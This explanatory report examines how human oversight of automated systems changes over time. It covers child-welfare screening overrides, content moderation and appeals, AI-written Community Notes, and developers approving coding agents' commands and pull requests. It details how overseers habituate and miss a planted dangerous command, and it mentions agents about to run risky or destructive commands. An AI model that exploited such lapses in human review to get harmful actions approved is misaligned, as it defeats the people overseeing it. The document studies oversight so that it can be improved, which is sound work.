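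It is also unclear whether the overrides made decisions more accurate overall. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared staff's decisions from 2016 to 2018 with those the algorithm would have made alone. In their first analysis, the algorithm was accurate for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. With updated data from the county, the figures were 48.4% for the algorithm and 50.4% for staff. A similar change in records could mislead an organisation that compares oversight in two years.

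The effect on racial disparities was more robust. In the updated analysis, the algorithm alone would have screened in Black children at a rate 17.9 percentage points higher than the rate for white children, compared with a gap of 7.1 points in the decisions staff actually made.

### Screeners who never worked without the tool

About five years after the launch, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. Most knew little about how the tool worked. The screen showed a number or a "mandatory" message without an explanation, and the county deliberately shared few details to keep staff from manipulating the inputs. Some staff still experimented by calculating a score with and without a particular relative to see what changed, and screeners made a game of guessing scores in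 advance.

Staff overrode scores for reasons the tool could not take into account. In one case, the score seemed high because the calculation included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, screeners suspected that feuding parents were repeatedly reporting each other, which raises the score even if the child is safe.

These habits suggest that staff weren't approving scores automatically. But staff knew that researchers were watching and had agreed to think aloud, which could have made them more careful. The researchers also saw screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool.

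New staff may rely more on the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners could spot faulty scores partly because they had learned to interpret the raw records before the tool existed. Four of the nine screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues met had never worked without the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, another study of Allegheny, found that less experienced screeners followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without it.

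If experience without the tool helps people catch its errors, the office could catch a smaller share of them as experienced staff leave, even if no individual becomes less careful. A pilot would not show this because everyone in it learned the job without the tool. But screeners who follow the score more closely do not necessarily make worse decisions, and nobody appears to have tested whether newer screeners miss more errors.

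*Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the county's human services department, reports that supervisors regularly override the tool's defaults. This is some evidence that they have not started approving the defaults automatically, but "regularly" is too vague to compare with the 34% of mandatory labels that staff overrode in the first 17 months.

### How organisational pressure affects overrides

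Staff who rarely override scores have not necessarily stopped thinking, because they may notice a doubtful score and decide that changing it is not worth the trouble. Suppose a caseworker reads 1,000 cases carefully and doubts 60 of the scores, 30 of which are wrong. If overriding takes one click, the caseworker changes all 60 and corrects 30 errors. If it takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, the caseworker might pursue only the 20 clearest cases and correct 15 errors.

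The override rate falls from 6% to 2% and the number of corrected errors halves, although the caseworker reads as carefully as before. A colleague who skims most cases could also have an override rate of 2%. The first caseworker needs an easier procedure, but the colleague needs a reason to read cases carefully.

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* reports that organisational pressures and incentives can affect how much staff rely on the tool, whether or not they trust it. *How context matters* (2025), a study of Poland's profiling system, argues that earlier research focused on overseers' cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. It identifies four kinds of influence: policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology.

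Time limits make staff less likely to notice an error or act on it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice.

Requiring approval discourages overrides most when approval is hard to get. In Allegheny, staff needed approval to screen out a report with a mandatory label, yet they screened out a third of these reports. This may be because a supervisor reviewed every recommendation anyway and sat in the same open office, so asking took little effort. The requirement applied only to screening reports out, so any pressure it created favoured investigating families.

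Fear of blame can also discourage overrides, because following the score protects officials from blame, much as Kentucky's default may have protected judges. But accountability does not always increase deference. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which it made people less likely to follow automated advice uncritically. The effect probably depends on what staff have to justify. Accepting the score is the safe choice when they must explain only their departures from it, but having to explain every decision gives them a reason to check it.

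These pressures may be weak during a pilot. If managers later tighten deadlines or add a form, overrides could drop within days. Complacency would usually reduce them more slowly, so the timing of a drop can help show which problem an organisation has.

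## Review quality in content moderation over time

Content moderators decide whether social media posts break a platform's rules, usually under heavy time pressure. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites a report that moderators get through 600 to 800 items a day, or one every 36 to 48 seconds over an eight-hour shift. Platforms have combined moderators with automated systems for years, so their records could show how checking changes once it is routine, but they publish very little of this evidence.

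### How platforms divide the work

A classifier is a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. If the estimate is high enough, the platform may remove the post automatically. Less certain cases and posts that users report go into a queue for human review, as *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) explains. *QUEST* (2021), which simulates these queues, describes how reviewers also check a sample of the posts the classifier flagged so that the platform can measure the classifier's accuracy.

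Reviewers can correct a classifier's wrong flags, but they can correct its misses only if someone reports the posts or the platform happens to sample them. A moderator could therefore judge every item in the queue correctly while most of the missed violations stay online.

In an audit, a second reviewer checks some of a moderator's decisions against the rules. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, warn that auditors also make subjective judgments and may disagree with one another. Suppose that moderators and auditors each judge 95% of posts correctly and make their mistakes independently. They would agree on 90.5% of yes-or-no decisions, which would be the moderators' audit score. If training raised the auditors' accuracy to 99%, the score would rise to 94.1% even though the moderators had not improved.

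Someone whose post was removed can also appeal to the platform, and in the European Union someone who reported a post can appeal a decision to leave it up.

### No long-term studies of moderators

No published study appears to have followed the same professional moderators for weeks or months and measured their accuracy, their agreement with the classifier or their time per item. Companies that employ contract moderators do not seem to publish audit scores either.

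The nearest evidence comes from paid online workers who judged whether statements were true. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports average times per statement of 222, 168, 182 and 140 seconds in four successive batches, with lower-quality judgments in later batches. Workers may have put in less effort, but they also sped up within each batch, which the study attributes to learning. If different people took part in the later batches, the decline might reflect who signed up rather than a change in anyone's habits.

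Researchers have paid more attention to the psychological harm that moderation can cause than to how review quality changes over time. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024) lists moderators' well-being and their accuracy as separate objectives. Evidence of distress is a good reason to improve working conditions, but it does not show that accuracy declines, because a distressed moderator may still judge posts accurately. Moderators who are happy in their work may also approve posts by reflex.

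### Platforms' own figures on mistakes

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its policies in January 2025 to allow more speech. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that enforcement mistakes in the US had halved, and in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that they had fallen by more than 75%. But the number of mistakes will usually fall when a platform removes less. If it removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and later removes 500, 50 of them wrongly, its mistakes have halved but each removal is as likely to be wrong as before.

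Meta then began to publish its precision (the share of removals that were correct), which avoids this problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put worldwide precision at more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram by the end of June 2026. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong may therefore have fallen from almost 13% to about 8%.

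The improvement may have little to do with human reviewers, because precision covers automatic removals as well as theirs. Precision also leaves out violating posts that stayed up. Meta calculates it by having people relabel a sample of removed posts. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements.

Meta's closest measure of what it misses is prevalence, an estimate of how often people see violating content. The estimate also depends on who labels the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram as 0.06–0.07% in one quarter and 0.09–0.11% in the next. Meta attributes this apparent rise of about half to better training and new procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. Meta also said it would start using AI to help measure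 prevalence, which could again make new figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires many more companies to publish moderation data, but the first reports in a common format were due only in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Earlier reports are hard to compare, so there is not yet enough comparable data over time to judge whether reviewers are getting better or worse.

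### Why reversals on appeal mislead

The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own complaint systems since the law took effect. This share depends on which users appeal and who reviews the appeals, so it should not be read as an error rate.

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts a year, 1,000 of them wrongly. In the first year, the appeal form is long, so most people who complete it have a good case. In the second year, the platform adds a one-click appeal button, and many more people appeal, including some with weak cases. In the third year, a new team that is reluctant to overrule colleagues takes over the reviews.

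| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals appealed | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| Correct removals appealed | 180 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Wrong removals reversed | 360 | 450 | 250 |
| Correct removals reversed | 9 | 90 | 36 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 64% | 23% | 12% |

The share of successful appeals falls by more than 50 percentage points, although 10% of removals are wrong every year.

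Real figures vary just as much. Automattic's *User Appeals* reports that the company, which owns Tumblr, approved 43% of appeals in the first half of 2025 from users whose own content or accounts it had acted against. Its *Appeals by Reporters* shows that in the second half of the year it approved only 1% of appeals from people who had reported someone else's content. But the first group included 1,441 duplicates, and 144 of the 153 appeals in the second group did not challenge an earlier decision. Without these, the rates would be 52% and 11%, and the 11% is one success out of nine.

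An outside reviewer may reach different conclusions from the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms. Courthouse News reports that the centre examined more than 1,400 decisions to leave up reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them. People who appeal to an outside body probably have stronger cases than most, so this does not mean that platforms get 70% of all such decisions wrong. The centre received nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025, so the mix of people appealing may have changed.

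### Community Notes as a pilot

X, formerly Twitter, publishes the data and code for its Community Notes programme, which makes it much easier to study than paid moderation. Volunteers write short corrections to posts they consider misleading, other volunteers rate these notes, and the notes that pass appear beneath the posts. The programme is a useful example of a small pilot that became routine, although at first it was not human oversight in the usual sense, because volunteers were checking people's posts instead of a machine's outputs.

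The pilot, called Birdwatch, began in January 2021 with volunteers in the US. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, Twitter's own evaluation, report that 2,558 people wrote 15,368 notes in the first 45 weeks. Under an early rule, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". Twitter replaced this with a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It models each rating as:

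predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal after accounting for the other terms, and it must reach 0.40 for the note to appear. If only one political side likes a note, the viewpoint term explains most of that support and *i*ₙ stays low.

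The early results were good. In an April 2022 survey, people who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. In an experiment on Twitter, people who could see notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

But *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found that the wider launch had no statistically significant effect on retweets or likes. Both findings could be right, because the pilot experiment measured the effect of a note once people see it, while the effect of the launch also depended on how many posts received a note and how soon.

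Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, found that only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note received a visible one in the programme's first four years. They also cite research in which notes took 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. If a note cuts engagement by 30%, but only among the last fifth of the audience, it reduces the post's total engagement by about 6%. Averaged over all posts with a proposed note, the reduction is about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate, partly because a post that fewer people share also reaches fewer new readers. But it shows how notes could influence each reader as much as they did in the pilot and still have little effect overall.

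### Community Notes in routine use

The table shows how the programme has changed. The figures on writers come from *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). Those on English and Spanish notes come from the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA, 2025). The waiting times are medians for health-related notes and come from *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) and *Better with Experience* (2026).

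| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| People writing notes each month | Under 1,000 for most of 2021–22 | About 40,000 since late 2024 |
| New writers still active a year later | 40% (joined late 2023) | 31% (joined late 2024) |
| English notes shown | 9.5% (2023) | 4.9% (early 2025) |
| Spanish notes shown | 3.6% (2023) | 7.1% (early 2025) |
| English notes never rated | 8% (2024) | 17% (early 2025) |
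| Wait for a first note | 10.4 hours | 6–7 hours |
| Further wait for a verdict | 7.2 hours | 6–7 hours |

The number of writers grew enormously, but raters could not keep up with the English notes. DDIA downloaded its data in March 2025, when some of that year's notes were only days old, so its early 2025 figures are probably worse than the final ones. But Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, using data up to June 2026, also found that the share of notes shown had broadly declined since May 2024.

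This decline does not show that raters had become careless, because 87% of the notes written since the start of 2024 were still waiting for enough ratings, or for enough agreement between people with different views. Agreement is especially hard to reach on politics. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, which rates news sources, found no note on 93.1% of the false posts it examined about the 2026 US midterm elections. The notes that do appear may be very accurate. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about Covid-19 accurate, but nobody seems to have repeated that test to see whether accuracy has changed.

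Figures on delay need similar care. DDIA reports that the average time for a note to be definitively published fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in January 2023 X began locking each note's status after two weeks, and applied the rule to older notes too. The fall to exactly 14 days may mostly reflect this rule. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes appeared a median of 15.3 hours after the post, with a mean of 65.7 hours because some appeared very late.

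### Volunteers who now check AI

X began allowing AI systems to write notes in July 2025 while people continued to rate them, so the raters now check AI output. Columbia Journalism Review reported an early analysis in which eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. People still matter as writers, since X's own paper, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), reports that 41% of posts with a visible note had none written by AI.

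R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Based on raters' verdicts, X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that received a verdict, raters approved 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes. The AI notes may have been better, or the AI may have chosen posts on which people agree more easily. Raters may also have trusted confident writing with plenty of sources. There appears to be no published test of how often raters approve inaccurate AI notes.

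As AI writes more notes, the overall share of notes shown also becomes a poor guide to raters' behaviour. AI wrote 7.4% of the notes in that period, so about 9.6% of all notes were shown. If AI wrote 30% and nothing else changed, the share shown would rise to 11.6%, even though raters were no more active or careful.

### Fewer moderators and harder cases

Paid moderators are also losing work to AI. In March, Meta said in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that AI would take the lead wherever it consistently outperformed existing systems, while people would make the most complex and high-impact decisions. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The 90% in that title seems to refer to work rather than staff, since The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of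 content moderation with AI* (2026) describes a plan to give AI more than 90% of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year.

Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok is making similar cuts. In *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, Israel (2026) describes hundreds of job losses in Ireland and Spain, with some of the work moving elsewhere.

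If AI takes the easy cases, the remaining moderators will look less accurate even if they work just as carefully. Suppose they judge 98% of easy posts and 80% of hard ones correctly. Their overall accuracy would fall from about 96% when 90% of their cases are easy to about 84% when only 20% are. The moderators would probably also take longer over each post and disagree with the AI more often.

Overwork could produce some of the same symptoms. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Meta employee who told the Guardian about "skeleton teams", some cut by half or two-thirds. A fall in accuracy at Meta could therefore come from harder cases, overstretched staff or both.

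Review quality also depends on how common violations are in the queue. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022) reports that violations were very rare in a sample of all videos watched, but made up 13–20% of the videos a machine had flagged. Since people tend to miss rare targets, moderators who see mainly suspicious posts may catch a larger share of violations than before. Those who audit the AI's most confident decisions would see few errors and might miss many of them.

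Meta says that in its latest tests, AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Employees said that the AI often removed posts wrongly, especially in languages other than English. In March, Meta had announced much larger gains for adult sexual solicitation, where AI found more than twice as many violations as people and reduced mistakes by over 60%. But that was one policy area, which Meta may have chosen because the results were good, while the later figures are averages, so the difference is not evidence that the AI became worse in routine use.

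A platform could compare its moderators in 2024 and 2026 by asking one group of experts to regrade decisions from both years, using posts matched by type and difficulty and the rules that applied when each decision was made. This would be harder if the platform had dismissed its most experienced reviewers or let AI do the grading. An AI grader prone to the same mistakes as the AI moderator would mark them as correct, which would lower the published error rate.

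## Developers approving the actions and code of AI agents

Content platforms publish little about how their reviewers' checking changes over time, but software development leaves better records. Coding tools can log each approval, and anyone can read the reviews on public projects. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used AI coding agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026. The second survey was smaller, but many developers have clearly started supervising agents only recently.

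### Two separate checks

A developer gives a coding agent a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent edits files and runs commands until it has finished. The first check happens during this work, when the agent pauses to ask permission to run a command and the developer allows or refuses it. Many tools also let the developer approve a type of command permanently or turn the prompts off.

The second check comes at the end, when the agent submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal to add them to the project's code. A reviewer can approve the pull request, ask for changes or just comment. Once somebody merges the pull request, the changes become part of the project.

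Approving an agent's actions and reviewing its code catch different errors. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so even a perfect code review would miss it.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code do not necessarily look as carefully at the actions they approve. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, of whom 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these 105, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, but their answers suggest that a pilot testing only code review would reveal little about how developers handle permission prompts.

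### One dangerous command among many safe ones

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command.

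Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, while those who had seen 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. Anthropic does not give the size of each group. If everyone else blocked it at a rate between these two figures, the overall average of 13.6% means the late group had at most about 300 testers, about 15 of whom blocked the command. The gap is too large to be due to chance unless the late group was very small.

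However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is measured across different people, not within the same people as they tired. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest. Part of the decline could also be a reasonable response to learning that most commands were safe, as in the earlier model of checking.

Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. A pilot with very short sessions would have overstated the catch rate, but the 17% it found would still have been too low to be reassuring.

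The catch rate may be higher when developers work on their own projects. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts, so they may have concentrated on the coding. They also had no files of their own to lose. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Approving a strange command in someone else's test environment could be reasonable.

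Other features of the experiment could have inflated the catch rate. The planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas some harmful commands look ordinary. Developers also have deadlines. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything". Overall, 13.6% is probably too low for developers protecting their own work, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

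People did much better in a test with more frequent errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of these and refused only about 6% of the actions the task required.

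Yan's participants read plain descriptions of actions such as spending $25 on an airport lounge, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, whereas Anthropic's testers had only one unwanted command in a whole session. Since people tend to miss rare targets, this difference alone could explain much of the gap. The results also depend on which errors a study includes. Yan's participants blocked an unrequested phone call to the airport only 12% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time.

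### The case for an automated check

Anthropic published its experiment to support replacing most permission prompts with an automated check called auto mode. A classifier examines each command and lets it run unless it seems risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Readers can calculate from the published totals how often the testers and the classifier caught the same dangerous commands.

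| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Adding human review to the classifier on every command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6% in this test.

Anthropic does not say how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, so the comparison lacks a false rejection rate. It does report that at Gusto, a customer, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block, so the classifier was not blocking every command.

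Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that stops less often can do more work. It reports that people who use auto mode on its plans for organisations produce about 25% more pull requests. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the exact figures, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the design would have to be very unfair for the true result to be the opposite.

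In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans for individuals and small teams. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. The experiment gives little reason to expect these reviews to work, unless people check much more carefully when the stakes are obvious.

If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code also goes back to asking the user for approval. Developers would then see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them would be for suspicious actions. This might raise developers' catch rate, but there appear to be no results yet.

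### Approval rates in ordinary use

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. But if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of commands, so the approval rate is much weaker evidence of poor checking than the experiment is.

Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic approval rate of 93%. The share of refusals therefore seems to have fallen from 7% to 3%, possibly because people became less careful, the agent proposed better commands, or the mix of users changed.

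Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they don't approve everything automatically. However, a developer may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so this rate does not show that people catch more errors in plans than in commands.

Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts show a raw command on one line, while plans and previews of edits give much more information. A short command can start a long script that the prompt does not display. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 user reports, concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

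Some developers may therefore approve commands because they cannot tell what the commands do, and a rest break would not fix that. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve four of the survey's seven types of action without checking, including destructive commands. This could mean that having something concrete to inspect helps, or just that careful developers are more likely both to inspect changes and to check actions. Poor information cannot fully explain Anthropic's result, because its testers missed a clearly dangerous command.

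Many developers also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that automatically allowed some shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed. An evaluation that measures only how people answer prompts would leave out the commands that ran without one.

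### More automatic approval, but more interruptions

A developer can let the agent run, watch what it does and interrupt if something goes wrong, instead of approving each command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code were more likely to work this way. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

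More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent but have changed how they do it.

The rise in interruptions is evidence of active supervision, since developers who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt. But interruptions would almost inevitably rise somewhat when developers turn off approval prompts, because developers who see each command in advance can refuse it then and have less need to interrupt later. Interruptions could therefore nearly double while the total amount of checking falls.

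People also seem to interrupt mainly to steer the work. They most often did so to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous command, although some of the corrections may have done that. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

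Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions less closely, but were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. There was therefore no sign that they were replacing approval prompts with other forms of protection. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, though 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

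The comparison between new and experienced users has other weaknesses. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also had approval prompts switched on by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval could come from people switching to the setting they had always wanted. The data covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by the time the study came out would have taken about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

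Intervening less can also be a reasonable response to a better agent. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The February study is good evidence that experienced users supervise differently from new users, but it does little to show that they supervise as well. Watching and interrupting may work fine when an agent misunderstands a task, because the developer can notice the problem as the agent works. It probably works less well for a command that does permanent damage in a second. The August experiment suggests that approval prompts also catch few of those commands, so experienced users may have given up less protection than it seems.

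### Pull requests over seven months

For code review, the longest record comes from *Habituation at the Gate*, which followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. They submitted 11,429 reviews on public projects between January and July 2025. The researchers compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, and divided the reviews into ten equal groups by the reviewer's experience at the time.

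| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code (first and second halves) | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that asked for changes (first and last tenths) | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments per review (first and last tenths) | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review (first and last tenths) | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Median wait for a review (first and second halves) | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

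The rise in approvals is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the differences between reviewers. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

Most reviews contained only comments, so an approval rate of 30% does not mean that reviewers rejected the other 70%. One pull request can also go through several rounds of review before someone approves it. If every pull request eventually received one approval, each would have had an average of about 2.3 other reviews at first and 1.7 later. The change could therefore partly reflect reviewers asking for fewer rounds of revision, either because they had become less demanding or because the code needed less work.

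*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author and data, tested whether the comments had become less informative. It measured the variety of words, references to specific code and suggestions for action, and found no consistent decline. The average comment was about as long at the end (17.5 words) as at the start (17.6). Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but these seem to have been as substantial as before.

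### Comparison with human-written code

*Habituation at the Gate* also includes 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects, to test whether reviewers had become more lenient towards everyone, perhaps because they were busy. In January, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and human code 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. Yu and colleagues describe the trend for human code as flat instead of falling, but either way it did not rise.

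General leniency therefore seems unlikely. But careful reviewers would produce the same pattern if agents were getting better and people were not. The companies behind the agents all released updates during 2025. Developers may also have started giving agents more of the easy tasks, which would leave harder ones for people and lower the approval rate for human code. Agents' pull requests stayed about the same size, which is some evidence against this, though pull requests of the same size can differ in difficulty.

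*Habituation at the Gate* found that approvals rose with the number of agent pull requests a person had reviewed, but barely with the date. If approvals had risen only because the agents improved, the date should have mattered more. However, reviewers gain experience over time, so the two effects are hard to separate without a study designed to do so. Some reviewers probably also wrote the agents' instructions. If they learned to write better ones, the code would have improved as they gained experience, and they would have been right to approve more of it.

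The fall in comments does not settle the question either. *Habituation at the Gate* treats it as evidence of habituation, arguing that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting code as thoroughly. But the number of comments does not measure how carefully reviewers look, since a reviewer who reads every line of a better pull request will find less to comment on. Both explanations also predict that the people whose approval rates rose most would cut their comments most, as they did.

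The longer waits are similarly ambiguous. Each wait runs from when the agent opened the pull request to when the reviewer responded, so it includes any time the request spent in a queue. A growing backlog could explain the longer waits, and could also have led reviewers to approve code quickly once they got to it.

### Whether reviewers were right to trust the code

Neither study of these reviewers measured the quality of the code, so the higher approval rates may have been justified.

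Studies of what happens after a merge suggest that agents' code is often no worse than people's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and counted how often developers reverted (undid) them. The table shows these results beside the changes in approval from *Habituation at the Gate*, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Approval rate in reviewers' first half | Change in second half | Reverts compared with human code |
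|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 28.1% | +9.1 points (5.8 to 12.3) | No clear difference |
| Devin | 33.0% | +3.8 points (−0.8 to 8.3) | About 1.3 times as many |
| Codex | 35.5% | +1.8 points (−6.4 to 9.6) | About half as many |
| Cursor | 39.8% | −1.4 points (−14.8 to 10.3) | No clear difference |

Copilot's approval rate rose most, while the rate for Codex, which had the fewest reverts, barely changed. This is weak evidence for habituation, because if trust had simply followed quality, one might expect Codex's rate to have risen most. But reviewers had approved Codex's code more often than Copilot's from the start, so they may already have recognised its quality. The confidence intervals are also wide, and the revert rates do not show whether any agent improved between January and July 2025.

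*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found similar results. Within a week of merging AI-written code, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after merging other pull requests, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than specifically with fixing the AI's mistakes. The paper calls this result suggestive because it could not link each fix to the code that caused the problem.

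*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automated quality checker on 1,210 bug fixes that agents had written and developers had merged, drawn from the same dataset as the 400 reviewers. Most of the problems it found were poor coding practices. Bugs were less common but often severe. The paper concludes that a successful merge is not a reliable sign of good code, but it does not show whether reviewers missed more problems over time.

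Together, these studies make justified trust a serious possibility, but they cannot rule out habituation, because reverts and bug fixes reflect only the problems that somebody noticed. If developers read agents' code less carefully both before and after merging it, faults could remain there for longer than 90 days. The most plausible explanation is that trust and habituation both contributed to the 6.7-point rise, but the data give no good basis for saying how much.

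### Decline within a session and over months

The evidence that attention declines is stronger within a session than over months. In Anthropic's experiment, the commands were dangerous whether they appeared early or late in a session, so testers were wrong to approve them more often after seeing many prompts. Over several months, developers may be right to approve more often because the agent has improved.

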